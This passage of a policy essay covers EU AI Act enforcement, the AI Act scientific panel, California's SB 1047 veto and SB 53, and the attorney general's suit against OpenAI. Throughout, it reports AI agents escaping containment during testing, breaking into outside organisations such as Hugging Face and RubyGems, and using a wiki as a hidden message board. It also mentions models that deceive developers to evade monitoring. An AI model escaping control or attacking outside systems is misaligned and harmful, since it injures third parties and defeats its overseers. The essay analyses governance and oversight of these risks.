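Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can request documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. METR and Britain's AISI have no comparable powers.

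A fine of three per cent of annual sales equals about 11 days of sales. A company that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early might treat the fine as a business expense, so the power to order a recall is probably the stronger deterrent. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk to order a provider to reduce risks after an evaluation. This wording seems closer to the American *Ethyl* ruling than to the Benzene decision, because it doesn't require the Commission to show that harm is more likely than not.

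The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if the dialogues fail. These dialogues can fix problems quickly, but outsiders can't see what a company agreed to or what officials allowed.

In 2026, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. But providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

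The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into outside organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and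 Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

These cases may depend on whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research, and both companies' agents broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures. If those experts are right, the EU's duty to evaluate doesn't cover harm that a model causes during an evaluation.

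The duty to report incidents is also unclear. The Act requires providers to report "serious" incidents without undue delay, but doesn't make clear how serious they have to be. OpenAI reported that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but it filed no report about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In practice, the provider first decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and the AI Office can dispute a decision not to report only if it hears about the incident from someone else.

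The AI Office may also lack the staff to test many models itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

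### The scientific panel

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the panel. The Commission selects members through a public call, for expertise in AI, its effects or fields such as fundamental rights. It aims for one to three experts from each EU country and each closely associated country, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries.

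During their term, members can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that might reasonably seem to undermine their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The regulation sets no waiting period for people who recently left an AI company. A long one would exclude many people who know how companies test their models, so disclosure is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if someone acts on what members disclose.

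The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The Commission chooses the members and appoints the chair, although the panel recommends a candidate. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. These ties matter little when the panel wants to criticise a company, but they could matter if it wanted to criticise the AI Office for doing too little.

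### One alert from start to finish

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

Suppose a provider's framework treats a cyber risk as acceptable if the model succeeds at a certain attack less than 5% of the time. The provider's evaluators record 60 failures in 60 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the success rate, and the provider releases the model. A member of the panel then tries the same task with better tools and gets nine successes in 60. If the true rate with those tools were only 5%, nine or more successes would happen about 0.3% of the time. The provider's result was correct for its own set-up, but with better tools the model's success rate is well above the provider's limit.

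The member can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission. However, the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so the work would probably be unpaid.

The member would need the Commission to appoint them as the official rapporteur for the task before they could see the provider's test records. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, would have to support the request for the records. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains the records, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see them.

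The alert needs votes from at least 31 of the panel's 60 members, a majority. Most of them would vote on confidential evidence they had not read, and would have to trust three colleagues as the public has to trust METR. Once the AI Office has the complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the case. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

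| Question | Who answers it | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model succeed with these tools? | The member who tests it | Scientific |
| Could real attackers build similar tools? | The panel | Scientific, but hard to settle |
| Is there "reason to suspect" a risk at EU level? | At least 31 members | Partly scientific, partly a judgment about how much evidence is enough |
| Should the AI Office investigate or close the alert? | The AI Office | Policy, within legal limits |
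| Should the provider fix, restrict or recall the model? | The Commission | Policy, within legal limits |

Science alone can't settle the panel's vote on whether to alert the AI Office, because members may disagree about whether a missed risk or a false alarm would be worse. But "reason to suspect" is a low standard, which makes the panel less likely to repeat what happened with Alar, when scientific advisers in effect delayed a regulator by demanding better studies. A false alarm also does limited damage, because an alert leads only to a decision about whether to look further.

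If the AI Office refuses a request for information, it has to give the panel its reasons, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. As aducanumab showed, an agency can lose a great deal of trust by overriding experts without properly explaining why. The AI Office should publish its reasons for closing an alert anyway, leaving out confidential details.

The panel has helped with enforcement in a less formal way. It contributed questions to the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment and explain what they had changed as a result. This is close to what Jasanoff recommended, because the scientists were involved before the officials had decided how to interpret the evidence.

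### Do evaluations borrow the authority of standards?

The panel checks how companies apply the Code, but the Code itself set out who makes which choices. Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs, who study information and technology at the University of Michigan, warn in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026) that relying on evaluations can hand policy choices to companies and AI specialists.

In other fields, Abdu and Jacobs explain, a technical standard is an agreed way to do something, which experts develop by consensus, often under a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most standards are voluntary, so their authority depends on that process. An evaluation then checks whether a product meets the standard. In AI, they argue, the evaluation comes first and takes the place of the standard. A company or research group releases a test, often without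 consulting anyone affected, and policymakers treat it as though it had a standard's authority.

They call this the "standards metaphor" and think it moves authority from regulation to tests, and from specialists in fields such as privacy and civil rights to specialists in AI. A company that has built a test for bias or child safety also starts to look like an expert on that subject. Because there are many tests and little agreement on which to use, the company can pick those that suit it.

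This fits some of the evidence about company thresholds well. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, had to agree that an uplift of 2.8 was acceptable. It is harder to show that policymakers have been misled. Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on how companies and governments describe their own work, which shows what those companies and governments want people to believe but not whether anyone believes it. Abdu and Jacobs also describe Britain's AISI as one of the groups in charge of AI standards, although it is not a regulator.

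Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate that the science of testing AI was much less developed than the science of testing cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs use this as one of their main examples and read it as a case for delaying regulation and putting industry's expertise at the centre. His testimony could have that effect, but Amodei was right about the science, and a regulator who ignored this would have trusted tests too much.

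Their examples are mainly American, and the EU did hold a public process to write its voluntary Code. The Commission appointed nine independent experts to chair and vice-chair the safety chapter, and they spent nine months on it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They published drafts and revised them after comments. For example, participants had until 30 March to respond by survey to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

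This answers part of the criticism. Companies did not write the Code alone, and those that sign it have to define their tiers before they see the results. But the chairs collected comments and then decided what to write, so the Code came from consultation rather than consensus. Most of the chairs were specialists in AI or AI policy, although they included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission set up an Advisory Forum with members from civil society, universities and industry, but not until almost a year after the Code came out.

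More importantly, the public process stopped before the most political choices. It produced an agreed list of steps for assessing risk, but each company still picks its own tests and limits, and the Code sets no standard for how much risk the public should have to bear. Abdu and Jacobs want real standards to come before evaluations, and they want procedures that represent the public when both are written.

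### The case for "state of the art"

A formal standard might have led to worse tests. Standards bodies work slowly, and an AI test can become useless within months, as Anthropic found when every new model passed its threshold on one virology test. If the Act had required CyberSecEval 2 with its original set-up, a company could have met its legal duty with a result that badly understated the model's capabilities. A duty to use the "state of the art" obliges the company to adopt better methods as they appear, without waiting for lawmakers.

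The rest of the AI Act provides some evidence for this. The rules for high-risk systems depend on formal standards, and Lawfare reports that the Commission tied its proposed delay to whether the standards were ready. The duties on general-purpose models relied instead on a code and the state of the art, and the AI Office could start enforcing them on schedule.

The phrase "state of the art" is weak because the companies do much of the work that defines it. They have the newest models, large testing teams and private results. If all of them elicited their models' capabilities poorly, each could point to the others to show that it met the standard. The AI Office can counter this by using the best method anyone has demonstrated as the benchmark, including methods from academics, AISI or its own panel. To do that, the Office would need more testers than it has now.

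The "state of the art" requirement can keep methods up to date, but not the limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office receives the signatories' frameworks, so it could start by publishing the range of risk tiers that companies use. If one company accepted ten times as much risk as another, the public could then ask why the law allowed both.

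## California and how much evidence a law should wait for

No AI model had caused a catastrophe when the EU required companies to evaluate their most capable models. California politicians have argued since 2024 over whether a law should wait for stronger evidence of danger. The outcome affects much of the industry, since 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based in the state, by Governor Gavin Newsom's count.

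### The veto of SB 1047

In late August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener. The bill had support from both parties but divided AI researchers (Kohler and Klaus, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, 2024). It would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to shut down any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill also called for yearly outside audits and a new state board.

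Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected partly because the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training. A small specialised model might be just as dangerous, he argued, and a large one might do only harmless work.

His other objection concerned evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He said a California-only approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science".

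Newsom did not specify how much evidence would be enough. A trajectory analysis is a forecast, so he apparently accepted evidence about harms that had not happened yet. But he also praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and pointed to bills he had signed on "specific, known risks", which suggests that someone has to demonstrate a danger first. If a model failed every dangerous task today but its successors were improving quickly, a legislator could cite a forecast to justify a rule, but not a demonstrated danger. American judges had disagreed in a similar way over benzene and lead in petrol.

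In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

### The working group's answer

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It counted history, modelling and simulations as evidence, along with empirical research. On that view, a legislator can cite another industry's behaviour or a model of a possible attack without waiting for an AI disaster.

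The group agreed with Newsom that size alone should not determine which models a law covers, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. But its members did not advise the state to wait. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they know and others check it. "Transparency alone is insufficient", they wrote, in a passage quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), because tobacco companies had managed to distort public understanding despite the available evidence. (ARI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group.)

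### What SB 53 requires

Wiener wrote a narrower bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. These are the main provisions of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025):

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure |
| Large frontier developer | A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year |
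| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report | Developers must publish one before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model |
| Incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
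| Internal use | Large developers must send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek |

The law also protects whistleblowers. A framework must cover cybersecurity for unreleased weights, internal governance and responses to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

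SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own capability thresholds but requires it to describe them. The law's revenue and computing power figures determine which companies must comply, and its figure of 50 casualties determines which dangers they must consider. None of these figures sets how likely a disaster must be before a company has to hold back a model.

The $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. It is also legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. This rewards vagueness, because a promise of "appropriate measures" gives the attorney general almost nothing to enforce, unlike a promise to delay a release if uplift exceeds 2.8. Legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, according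 to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

### The case against waiting for proof

Newsom's veto is one of the main examples in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025). They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a government that demands a great deal before acting may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence and often don't have to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, since an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury.

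The evidence that researchers do publish is also skewed. They tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them get money or jobs from the companies that regulation would affect. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. Nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

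Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used the demand for proof to delay regulation. Their examples include tobacco, acid rain and climate change, where companies promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and then called for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

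This history shows that a demand for proof can be dishonest, but not that Newsom's was. One of the paper's examples dates from 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who asked for more proof then were resisting strong evidence. In 2024 there was far less evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, so someone could sincerely ask for more. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians rarely write about needless rules that a demand for proof prevented.

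The argument about missing evidence is stronger. The earlier threshold of 9.2% for adopting a ten-year rule assumed that waiting a year would settle whether the danger was real. If nobody has to gather the evidence and waiting settles nothing, the threshold falls to 1%, because the rule imposes a burden of 10 units over ten years and prevents losses of 1,000 if the danger is real. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence therefore has a good reason to support laws that produce it.

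### The case for waiting

Casper and colleagues quote several of their opponents. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also worried that SB 1047 would harm American competitiveness. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that policymakers should not act on estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there is no past data to calibrate them.

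A rule based on a mistaken theory of harm burdens every company it covers, including those with harmless models, and may slow useful research. It can also be hard to repeal. The 1958 ban on carcinogenic food additives remained law long after chemists had learned to detect far smaller traces.

Casado is right to ask about marginal risk, which uplift trials are meant to measure. The argument about calibration is weaker, because if nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can show that it is small. The lack of data therefore does not favour inaction, and legislators still have to decide which mistake would be worse.

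The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. One of the articles they criticise, by Li and sixteen others, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. (Casper and colleagues complain that five of those authors, including Li, did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.)

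SB 1047 was hard to classify because it combined process rules, such as safety plans and audits, with liability and a requirement to be able to shut models down. SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules, so it appealed to people on both sides. A legislator can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still want companies to disclose what they know about the risk. The law includes several of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises it for leaving room to build rules "around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

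However, the compromise only postpones the original dispute. Legislators never specified which findings would justify a stricter law, so after any incident the two sides can still disagree about whether it was a warning or a minor event. They could have set a threshold in SB 53, for instance by requiring outside audits once a developer had lost control of a model a certain number of times. They would then have had to decide how much evidence was enough before they knew which company it would affect.

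SB 53 also lacks a systematic way to check what companies disclose. ARI warned that without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports showed that a true statement can still omit important uncertainty.

### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says that previously hypothetical dangers were documented in the year after the law passed. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policies, and reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

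But the most striking evidence of the year became public when OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face break-in and invited METR to investigate. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener thinks that was a mistake. Legislators wanted early evidence of danger, but the law treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, which companies must report, only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

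The state may have received other reports in confidence. It does not have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how much officials have learned from SB 53.

The break-in quickly changed the politics. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The agencies had to make recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, wider incident reporting and "kill switches" for shutting models down (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

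Newsom could fairly claim that he waited for evidence and then acted on it. As far as anyone knows, the delay did limited damage, but that was partly luck, because the first serious incident might not have been mild enough to serve as a warning.

Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The report discloses that several of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome: one author to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another author to the state office that receives the incident reports.

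California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state will approve independent verification organisations that developers can hire to audit them. If someone later sues a developer, a court can consider the audit, but it doesn't settle the case. The criteria for approving these organisations are due by May 2027. Under AB 1405, AI auditors will have to join a public registry from 2029. As Moses points out, neither law requires a developer to have an audit. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to have one every six months.

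Many of these bills acknowledge a lack of standards for judging AI systems or the auditors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An auditor can still check whether a company told the truth and followed its own framework. But unless someone sets a limit on risk, the auditor can only judge a model's safety by the company's own idea of what is safe enough.

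### The suit against OpenAI

A judge may have to decide part of that question first. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI also allegedly broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused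 to give investigators full details. None of these allegations has been tested at trial.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

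*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money that others lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. A defendant would owe $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted once, and $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers counted, but a court order could matter more than either amount.

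To decide whether OpenAI acted unreasonably, the court would need some idea of which safeguards a careful developer would have used. SB 53 offers little help, because it leaves that choice to companies. The judge could compare OpenAI's conduct with its own policies, but this would favour companies that had promised less. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. That would work well if one company lagged behind the others, but less well if they all shared the same weakness, as OpenAI's reply implies. American courts have sometimes rejected common practice as an excuse. In 1932 a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them.

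The court would also have to judge what OpenAI could have foreseen before July, while knowing what happened afterwards. Bonta has an easier task in one respect than the legislators of 2024, who had to argue about a harm nobody had seen, because he can point to an actual attack and to warnings OpenAI had published. Other developers may respond by publishing fewer warnings, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory. If the parties settle, the court may never say which safeguards would have been enough.
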